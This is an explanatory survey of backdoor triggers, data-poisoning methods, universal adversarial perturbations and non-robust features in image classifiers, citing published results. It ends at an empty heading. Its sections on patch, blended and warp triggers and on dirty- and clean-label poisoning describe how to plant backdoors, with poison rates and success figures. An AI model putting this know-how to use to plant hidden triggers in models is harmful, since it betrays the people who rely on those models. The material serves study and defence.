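# Backdoor triggers, universal adversarial perturbations and non-robust features: how they are related

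## What adversarial perturbations, universal perturbations and backdoor triggers are

An adversarial perturbation and a backdoor trigger are both small changes to an input that make a neural network give a wrong answer. To find an adversarial perturbation, an attacker studies a finished model that was trained without tampering and computes a change that fools it. A trigger works because an attacker tampered with the model beforehand, usually by planting altered examples in its training data, so that the model responds to a pattern the attacker chose. This planted response is called the backdoor. Most research on both concerns image classifiers, where it is easy to change an input slightly and measure the size of the change.

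### Classifiers and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a function that takes an image $x$ (a list of pixel values) and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Its prediction, $k(x)$, is the class with the highest probability. Its output also depends on its weights $\theta$, often millions of numbers. To set the weights, the trainer picks a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the model gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The trainer then changes the weights in many small steps to lower the average loss over the training examples, using the gradient of the loss to determine which way to move each weight.

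An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. The change must stay within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, since otherwise the attacker could simply replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes may not exceed $\varepsilon$. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer by raising the loss on the correct label, while a targeted attack seeks a particular wrong answer, the target class $t$, by lowering the loss on $t$.

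The standard way to compute such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the untargeted step as

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(i)}, y)\right).$$

PGD starts at the image, or at a random point within the budget around it. It moves every pixel by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. It then applies $\Pi$, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge, and repeats both steps. The loss levels off after a few rounds. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around single test images and found that the runs reached very similar losses, although the end points were far apart. An ordinary image therefore has many adversarial perturbations around it that are about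 equally effective, and nothing in PGD selects a particular one.

The defence that came out of this work, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{r \in S} L(\theta, x + r, y)\right].$$

$S$ is the set of changes that the budget allows. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on the perturbed image $x + r$ with the correct label. In 2017, models trained this way had an accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and more than 89% on MNIST (handwritten digits) under the strongest attacks tried. Any protection extends only to changes inside $S$.

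### Universal perturbations

PGD as described computes a fresh perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single one could serve for nearly all images. They defined a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) as a vector $v$ that meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_x\left[k(x+v) \ne k(x)\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

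The change must be small, and it must alter the model's answer on all but a share $\delta$ of images. Their algorithm goes through a sample of images one at a time. If $v$ does not yet fool the model on an image, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image across the boundary into another class, adds it to $v$, and shrinks $v$ to fit the size limit. It stops once $v$ fools the model on enough of the sample.

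With 10,000 sample images and a limit of 10 per pixel (on a scale of 0 to 255), the method changed the answers of six networks on 78% to 94% of 50,000 held-out photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. With only 500 sample images, fewer than one per class, it still fooled one of the networks more than 30% of the time. The perturbation for one network, VGG-19, also changed more than half of the answers of each of the other five.

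This *fooling rate* counts any change of answer, so it is a looser measure than those usually used for backdoors. A targeted UAP has to meet the stricter condition $k(x+v) = t$. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that even their untargeted UAPs sent most images to a few "dominant" labels, which the algorithm was not designed to target. An untargeted UAP can therefore behave a little like a trigger.

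### Backdoors and their triggers

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who pays somebody else to train a model, or who downloads one. The user will test the model before accepting it, so the attacker needs it to pass the test and misbehave only when the trigger is present. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, write this as two conditions on the tampered weights $\theta^*$, where $G(x)$ is the image with the trigger applied and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are small:

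$$\Pr\left[k_{\theta^*}(x) = y\right] \ge 1 - \epsilon_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr\left[k_{\theta^*}(G(x)) = t\right] \ge 1 - \epsilon_2.$$

The first is normal accuracy on clean inputs, and the second is a high attack success rate (ASR). *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) computes the ASR only over images whose true class is not $t$. Without this restriction, a model with no backdoor would have an ASR of about 10% on ten equally common classes.

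Wang and Zhao add that a clean model should hardly react to the trigger. Otherwise, a high ASR is poor evidence that someone planted a backdoor. The classic triggers pass this check. *TARE* (2026), a study of backdoor defences, reports success rates of about 0.8%, 0.8% and 2.6% for the three most familiar kinds of trigger on models never exposed to them.

These three kinds are the patch, the blended trigger and the warp. A patch overwrites a few pixels. In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues used a patch as small as one bright pixel in a corner. For each of the 90 pairs of source and target digit, the tampered model gave the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. In their traffic-sign experiments, a sticker-sized patch caused more than 90% of stop signs to be classified as speed-limit signs.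 One of their models made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it.

A blended trigger is a pattern laid faintly over the whole input image. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) defines the blended image as $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)x$, where $x$ is the original image, $p$ is the pattern (such as a cartoon cat or random noise), and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the pattern shows.

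A backdoor trigger can be a warp of the image, with no added pattern. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) shifted the pixels of each image slightly along one smooth, fixed displacement field and reached an attack success rate of 99.55% on CIFAR-10. People who tried to tell warped images from clean ones were wrong 28% of the time, compared with 7% for patches. Networks trained in the usual way on warped images tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran had to add images with other, random warps and correct labels before the networks responded to the intended warp. The feature a model learns can therefore differ from the pattern the attacker applies.

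Researchers still use all three kinds of backdoor trigger as test cases. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) plants backdoors in its models using a white corner patch, the same patch blended in at a weight of 0.2, and a warp.

### Poisoning the training data

The usual way to install a backdoor is to add the trigger to some training images and then train the model as usual. The share of altered images is called the poison rate. Gu and colleagues found that 10% was enough for their digit classifier. Chen and colleagues needed a far smaller share, reaching an ASR above 90% with around 50 images in a face recognition dataset of about 600,000. The number needed depends on the trigger. In *TARE*, ten poisoned images raised the blended trigger's ASR from 2.6% to 13.4%, while the ASRs of the patch and the warp were barely higher than on models trained without them.

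In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker also changes the label of each altered image to $t$. For example, a bird with a white square in the corner is labeled a truck. Since nothing about the bird suggests a truck, the square is the only reliable clue to the label. The method's weakness is that a person can see the labels are wrong. Turner and colleagues put 100 such images in a set of 50,000 and ranked the whole set by how badly a standard classifier, trained on 1,024 clean examples, did on each image. About 20 of the 100 were among the worst 300.

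Clean-label poisoning avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class. Done naively, it mostly fails. When Turner and colleagues put a plain trigger on 25% of the target class's images and left the labels alone, only one class out of ten passed an ASR of 50%. The explanation they give is that the model can already recognise these images by their content, so it has little to gain from the trigger. Their remedy was to make the content harder to use, for instance by adding adversarial perturbations to the images before applying the trigger. Clean-label attacks still demand a lot of poison. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), two of them reached only 48% and 2% when the attacker altered a tenth of the target class, and the experiments used half of it instead. (A tenth of one class among ten equal ones is 1% of the training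 set, so it is worth checking which of the two a published poison rate refers to.)

### Two halves of one problem

Written as optimisation problems, a targeted UAP and a backdoor look much alike. The UAP search is

$$\min_{\|v\| \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L(\theta, x+v, t)\right] \quad\text{with } \theta \text{ fixed},$$

and backdoor training is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[L(\theta, G(x), t)\right] \quad\text{with the trigger fixed}.$$

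Both want the patterned image to land in class $t$. One holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pattern; the other holds the pattern fixed and adjusts the weights. The extra term in the second problem keeps the model accurate on clean images, and under data poisoning the ratio of poisoned to clean examples plays the part of $\lambda$. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, call the relation between attacking the input and attacking the model a "duality" and describe what each side pays. Changing the input costs fidelity, because the image looks less like the original. Changing the model costs specificity, because the new weights may also affect inputs that the attacker wanted to leave alone. (An attacker can also adjust pattern and weights together.)

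Adversarial perturbations and backdoors are symmetric enough that the same algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), can produce both. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) runs PGD on a trained model's weights, limiting how far each weight can move, until a given trigger works.

Adversarial training, like dirty-label poisoning, trains a model on altered images. It pairs them with their correct labels, so the model learns to classify them correctly despite the alteration, whereas dirty-label poisoning pairs them with the target class, so the model learns to predict that class when the alteration is present.

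The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) describes a universal adversarial patch as a "ghost" backdoor that a clean model has by nature, and lists two ways it differs from a trigger. The attacker can choose a trigger arbitrarily, while the universal patch depends on the model; and triggers usually succeed much more often, above all in targeted attacks. The first difference follows directly from whether the attack holds the model or the perturbation fixed. The second is a matter of degree, and the usual figures overstate how well UAPs compare, because a fooling rate counts any change of answer as a success. Another survey, *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), adds that adversarial attackers must run an optimisation against the model, while a backdoor attacker has the trigger ready. This distinction applies strongly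 to per-image perturbations but only weakly to UAPs, because an attacker computes a UAP once and can then reuse it.

| | Universal adversarial perturbation | Backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts, and when | An attacker, after training | An attacker, usually before or during training, who then applies the trigger to inputs |
| Access needed | The model's weights, its answers to queries, or a similar model | Some training data, the training process, or the weights |
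| Free choice of pattern | No, the search determines it | Yes |
| Typical success | 78–94% of images change to any other class (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | 90–99% or more go to the target class (Gu and colleagues; Nguyen and Tran) |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) point out in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* that a backdoor attack generally requires changing both the model and the input, while a UAP can achieve the same effect by changing only the input. But a backdoor allows triggers that no UAP search would produce, such as a single pixel in an ImageNet photograph. The trigger can even be something that already occurs in some inputs, such as a certain name in a film review, so those inputs need no alteration.

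Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also give the simplest account of how the two attacks are related. Both add a feature that the model treats as evidence for a class, but the adversarial attacker finds this feature in the model, while the backdoor attacker puts it there. Li and colleagues argue instead that the mechanisms are essentially different. They attribute adversarial perturbations to differences in how models and people process images, and backdoors to the ability of networks to learn almost any association in their training data. The disagreement depends on what a perturbation contains. An adversarial perturbation may contain non-robust features, which are real but fragile evidence about natural images, whereas a white square in the corner has no connection to trucks until an attacker makes the model associate the two. This leaves open whether the attacks use different kinds of feature or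 the same kind with different origins.

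## Adversarial perturbations as predictive but non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that an adversarial perturbation works because it changes patterns that predict the label. Earlier explanations mostly attributed adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or a shortage of training data, and so treated them as accidents. According to Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary training rewards a model for using any pattern that improves its accuracy. Some of these patterns are too faint for people to see, which also makes them easy for an attacker to reverse.

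### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal version assumes two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A *feature* is any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is *useful* if it correlates with the label, so that for some $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho.$$

It is *robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst change in the allowed set $\Delta$, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

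$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition, with $\rho$ clearly above zero, but does not meet the second for any $\gamma \ge 0$. It helps classify ordinary inputs, but an attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong class.

For example, suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first, $x_1$, equals $y$ in 90% of cases and $-y$ in the rest. The second, $x_2$, is more reliable but much smaller. It equals $0.05y$ in 95% of cases and $-0.05y$ in the rest. The scaled features are $f_1 = x_1$ and $f_2 = 20x_2$, with usefulness 0.8 and 0.9. Suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.1. The attacker can then lower $y \cdot f_1$ by 0.1, which leaves a robust usefulness of 0.7, so $f_1$ is robust. The same attacker can lower $y \cdot f_2$ by $20 \times 0.1 = 2$, which takes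 its average from 0.9 to −1.1, so $f_2$ is not robust.

A classifier trained only for accuracy should give $f_2$ more weight. Suppose it predicts the sign of $2f_1 + 3f_2$, which is right 95% of the time. On a typical input with $y = +1$ the score is 5, and after the attack it is $2(0.9) + 3(-1) = -1.2$, so the prediction flips. The attacker can do this to every input the classifier gets right. A classifier that uses $f_1$ alone is right only 90% of the time, but the attack does not lower its accuracy.

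Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a continuous version, in which the two classes are Gaussian clouds with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier predicts the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$. It gives great weight to directions in which the data vary little, because a short step there amounts to many standard deviations. The attacker's budget, however, counts a step of a given length the same in every direction, and the vulnerability comes from this mismatch. For small budgets, adversarial training replaces the true variance $s$ in each direction with

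$$\frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where $\lambda$ shrinks as the budget grows. A direction with almost no variance gets a variance of about $1/\lambda$, while a direction with a large variance hardly changes in proportion. The trained model therefore discounts the narrow directions, even though they predict the label well.

### Filtering the training data

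Ilyas and colleagues used a trained model to filter out fragile features, since nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones by hand. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. For each training image $x$, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as $x$ in the network's last layer before the output. They gave the adjusted image the label of $x$. What remained of the random image was unrelated to that label, so the useful features in the new dataset were approximately only those that the adversarially trained model used. They then used standard training to fit a new network to this "robust dataset". For comparison, they built a "non-robust dataset" in the same way, but with a normally trained model as the filter.

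| Training (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy, no attack | Under attack, $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 | Under attack, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

(A budget of 0.5 is enough to change every colour value in such an image by about 2 on the scale of 0 to 255.)

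Changing the dataset while keeping the same ordinary training raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method. Other architectures gave the same results, so the filtered images do not just encode the weights of the model that filtered them.

Later tests have made this half of the evidence look weaker. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked models trained on a robust dataset with AutoAttack, a set of attacks more reliable than PGD alone. They measured 19% accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, but about 12% against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 4/255 per pixel. They concluded that robust features alone cannot make a model robust. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured 2.0% for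 such a model at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They suggest instead that ordinary training recreated non-robust features from images that were supposed to contain only robust ones. When they used the newly trained model as a filter, it produced images that looked like those from an ordinary model. If they are right, the original filter did not isolate robust features as cleanly as the 2019 argument assumed.

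### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The stronger evidence comes from a second experiment. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class $t$, used PGD to compute a small perturbation that made an ordinary model classify the image as $t$, and stored the perturbed image with the label $t$. To a person, the new dataset looks wrongly labelled. In one version, they chose the targets at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every cat image received the label "deer". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original test set, with unaltered images and correct labels. They repeated the experiment on restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dogs and insects.

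| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, perturbations computed from an adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% | 25.2% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% | 5.8% |

The new network classified many photographs of deer correctly, although it had never trained on a correctly labelled deer, except by chance in the random version. Its score of 63.3% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 means that the perturbation towards "deer" contained something that real photographs of deer also contain. If the perturbations had exploited some quirk of the first model, the new network could have learned to connect that quirk with the labels, but it would have scored about 10%, because clean photographs do not contain the quirk.

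The fixed-target version is a harder test, because the visible content now predicts the wrong answer perfectly. A network that learned from the visible content would call clean cats deer and score close to zero. The network trained on these images gave the correct class for 43.7% of test photographs and the next class in the list for 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues instead computed the perturbations from an adversarially trained model, whose answers hardly change under such small perturbations, the network trained on the resulting images gave the correct class for 5.8% and the next class for 65.5%.

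The two-number example reproduces this pattern. If the targets are random and the attacker pushes both numbers towards $t$, the average of $t \cdot f_1$ is 0.1 and the average of $t \cdot f_2$ is 2. If the target is always the opposite class, the averages are −0.7 and 1.1. The robust feature then points away from the assigned label, while the non-robust feature still points towards it, as in clean data.

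This account also explains why adversarial examples often fool models other than the one they were computed for. Networks trained on similar data pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images. The better an architecture then did on the clean test set, the more often adversarial examples computed for the original ResNet-50 fooled ordinary models of that architecture. Ilyas and colleagues also suggested in passing that universal perturbations are non-robust features. Later researchers tested this with the same relabelling experiment.

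### Leaked robust features

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on this work, with replies. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the new networks might be learning from faint traces of robust features. In the two-number example with random targets, the attack raises the correlation between $f_1$ and the assigned label from 0 to 0.1, a small signal that a network can still learn from.

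Goh trained a linear model on only ten linear features, taken from a robust linear classifier. With the random-target images, the model reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, well above chance, so leakage accounts for some of the 63.3%. Its share could be larger, since a deep network may have robust features that a linear one lacks. With the fixed-target images, the same procedure gave 6.81%, below chance. The robust features in those images are misleading, as intended, so the 43.7% is the safer figure.

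Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the experiment is a form of distillation, in which the second network copies what the first one learned. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) largely agreed. They replied that the second network does acquire the first one's features, but that this would not help it on clean photographs unless those features were good for classification.

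### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

Another objection is that some adversarial perturbations contain no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, deliberately produced such perturbations by searching for changes that made one network predict the target class while ten other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, still predicted the correct one. With $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255, these perturbations fooled the original network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations fooled the original network 99.6% of the time and a new one 52.1% of the time.

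Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment. Networks trained on these special perturbations gave the correct class for 2.5% of clean test images and the next class for 75.9%, so they had learned from the visible content and not from the perturbations. Networks trained on PGD perturbations gave the correct class for 23.7% and the next class for 40.4%. This result is less favourable to the 2019 account than the original one, because the networks followed the visible content more often than the perturbations. With $\ell_2$ perturbations, the figures were 33.2% for the correct class and 27.3% for the next. How strongly a network prefers the non-robust features thus seems to depend on the details of the attack. Still, 23.7% is far more than the networks could have reached by learning only from visible content that pointed to the wrong class.

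Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule separates the two classes and withstands changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then altered its predictions on almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so overfitting to the wrong labels had created the weakness.

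Engstrom and colleagues accepted these points. Their claim was that enough adversarial examples come from useful features for the problem to persist in better, less overfitted models, not that all of them do. They added that, as their explanation of transfer predicts, models trained on perturbations that fail to transfer also fail to generalize.

Nakkiran called the definitions of useful, non-robust features vacuous, because for any robust feature one can define a fragile one that gives the same values on all natural data and differs only just outside it. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes a related case, a feature that counts as useful and non-robust because it adds a useless fragile part to a useful robust one. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definitions allow this, but answered with experimental evidence. An attack on such a feature would flip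 only its useless part, so a network trained on fixed targets would learn the robust part with the wrong label and fail on clean images, which their networks did not do. In practice, the relabelling experiment is therefore a better test than the formula of whether a perturbation contains a real feature.

Nakkiran also concluded that an attacker could use non-robust features to plant a wrong association in a model by poisoning its training data. The relabelling experiment amounts to dirty-label poisoning of a whole training set, with a different pattern on every image. Renaming the classes turns it into an attack that leaves every label correct. The attacker perturbs each training image towards the next class, and the trained model should then classify 43.7% of clean test images as the previous class.

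### How often attacks use each weakness

Both kinds of adversarial example exist, and in 2026 Crawford and colleagues investigated how common each is by scoring individual examples. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. The score is the distance this averaged output moves when the perturbation is added, divided by its typical distance between clean images from the two classes involved. A score near 1 means that the perturbation moves the averaged output about as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means that the output barely moves, so the perturbation exploits a flaw of one particular network, which Crawford and colleagues call an *adversarial bug*.

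They checked the distinction in two ways. First, they repeated the relabelling experiment: PGD perturbations gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, while perturbations made by Nakkiran's method gave 11.3% and 7.8%. Second, they applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used to train the networks. About 86% of the non-transferring examples went back to their original class, while 95% of the ordinary PGD examples kept the target class, much as a clean photograph keeps its class under such changes.

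The share of bugs falls as the budget grows. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.10.

| Budget per pixel ($\ell_\infty$) | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | 3.5% |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, which is common in this research, nearly every successful attack on the ordinary model changed features that the other networks also used. Bugs can be exploited with smaller perturbations, but PGD mostly changes features once the budget is large enough.

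The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that can shift slightly with little harm, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not change the average perturbation needed to change shared features, which stayed at 0.013 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 1. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

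All five networks have the same architecture, training procedure and data, so the score can't distinguish a flaw they share from a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, and that the method may not work where networks vary a lot between training runs.

### What sort of features they are

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many of the features in adversarial perturbations are small parts of visible patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose, rather than statistical artefacts unrelated to what people see. They took networks trained on relabelled images, where only non-robust features were useful, and tested them on filtered images, where only robust features were useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have scored at chance.

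With random targets, the CIFAR-10 networks scored 21% to 23% on test images filtered through adversarially trained models. Leakage could explain part of that, so the fixed-target networks are again the better control. They scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, barely above the chance rate of 10%, and 22% to 24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%. The robust features in their training sets were associated with the wrong class, so any score above chance is evidence for entanglement. That evidence is fairly good on ImageNet and weak on CIFAR-10. It suggests that the line between robust and non-robust features is less sharp than the definitions imply.

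Li and colleagues argued, in contrast, that non-robust features are too narrow to count as features. They trained networks on robust and non-robust datasets in four ways: ordinary supervised classification, and three methods that learn from images without labels (matching altered copies of the same image, filling in masked patches, and removing noise). They used a simple classifier on top of each network to measure how much it had learned. They then divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with the original images, and took the lowest of the four ratios. This was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones on CIFAR-10, and 0.67 and 0.13 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

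In 2023, Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, and compared them to a backdoor pattern. The features are similarly narrow in how they work, but they also predict the labels of unaltered photographs, which a planted pattern does not. Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that the features correlate with labels, and supervised networks in the 2023 experiments did learn from them. Those experiments do rule out the stronger claim that non-robust features describe the objects in a photograph as fully as robust ones do and that people fail to notice them.

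### Superposition

A newer explanation looks inside the network. Interpretability researchers often describe a network's internal state as a sum of directions, one for each feature it represents. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, a condition called *superposition*, but the directions then cannot all be at right angles. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ (of length 1) and strength $a_i$, the network reads the strength of feature $j$ as

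$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on natural images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can increase it by slightly activating many features. For example, if fifty features each have an overlap of 0.1 with an absent feature, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the absent feature's reading.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks whose features they knew exactly. They derived the best possible perturbation from the feature directions alone, and the perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with it. When they gave a network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. The account also covers transfer, because correlations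 in the training data limit how a network can arrange its features. As Stevinson and colleagues strengthened these correlations, separately trained networks learned similar arrangements and the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98%.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the bolder claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks, they found that more superposition led to more vulnerability, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They consider the relabelling experiment compatible with their claim, because a perturbation that works by interference still activates combinations of features that are useful on clean images.

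Ilyas and colleagues treat non-robustness as a property of a pattern in the data. In the superposition account, it depends on how a network stores the pattern, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another. Both accounts can be true, and Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

The support is weaker in realistic networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output and compared each attack's effect on uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from interference. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 in networks without a narrow layer. Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition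 in adversarially trained ImageNet models, but they could not change superposition in a full-sized network to test whether its robustness also changed.

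## What universal perturbations contain

An ordinary adversarial perturbation can be tailored to one image, whereas a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) has to work on thousands of images that have little in common. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that UAPs are non-robust features too. Later experiments partly support this, but also show that a UAP contains much less information about its target class than ordinary perturbations do.

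### Directions that many images share

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their UAPs by adding up small perturbations, each of which moved one more image across a class boundary. These perturbations did not cancel out, though they easily could have. On CaffeNet, an early image network, a UAP with an $\ell_2$ length of 2,000 (a typical image has a length of about 50,000) changed the network's answer on 85% of images, while a random vector of the same length changed it on 10%. Random noise would have to be about ten times as long to fool the network on a typical image.

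Their explanation is geometric. For each image $x$, the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, $r(x)$, is perpendicular to the nearest class boundary. They scaled these vectors to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix:

$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2} \;\cdots\; \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right].$$

The singular values of $N$ measure how much its columns spread out along each independent direction. If the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, these values would fall slowly. They fell quickly, so most of the vectors lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector from the span of the first 100 singular directions fooled 38% of new images, nearly four times as many as random noise not restricted to that span. The UAP algorithm does better because it searches for a good direction instead of taking a random one. A follow-up, *Analysis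 of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), adds that the boundaries of deep networks are consistently curved along shared directions, and proves that small UAPs must exist under such conditions.

The geometry explains why UAPs exist but not what the shared directions mean, though the dominant labels offer a clue. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph linking each class to the label that the network gave most of its images after the UAP was added. The graph split into separate groups, and most links within a group led to a single label. They guessed that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images. The UAP might also contain features of those classes, which is easier to test with UAPs designed to produce a chosen label.

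### Patterns that resemble the target class

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared targeted UAPs with ordinary targeted perturbations. They computed both with PGD, so universality was the only difference. For a UAP, they minimised the average loss on the target class over a *base set* of $K$ images; $K = 1$ gives an ordinary perturbation. Most of their experiments used an $\ell_2$ budget of 6 and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-M10, which groups 60 ImageNet classes into ten broad ones such as bird, dog and truck.

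When magnified, the ordinary perturbations looked like noise, whereas the UAPs contained faint bird and dog heads, outlines of trucks, and mushrooms. To check whether the network was responding to these parts, Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels out of a UAP, scaled them to equal length, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) of each patch on its own. The patches with the highest ASR were also the easiest to recognise as the target class, though the researchers judged this by eye, so this evidence is less precise than the success rates. The less recognisable patches also contributed, since overwriting them with copies of the strongest patches lowered the ASR in UAPs with an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

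In a second test, Park and colleagues shifted perturbations horizontally and vertically, wrapping pixels that left one edge around to the opposite edge. The ASR of ordinary perturbations fell to 10%, the chance level for ten classes, once the shift exceeded eight pixels. UAPs still had some effect after shifts of various sizes.

Much of this tolerance follows from universality. Let $T$ be a shift. A shifted photograph $T(x)$ is still an ordinary photograph, so a UAP $v$ should work on it. If shifting an image rarely changes the network's output, the network will usually classify $T(x) + v$ the same way as $x + T^{-1}(v)$, so the shifted pattern $T^{-1}(v)$ should work on the original photograph. The same argument applies to any other transformation that keeps photographs ordinary and doesn't change the network's output.

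### Less information about the class

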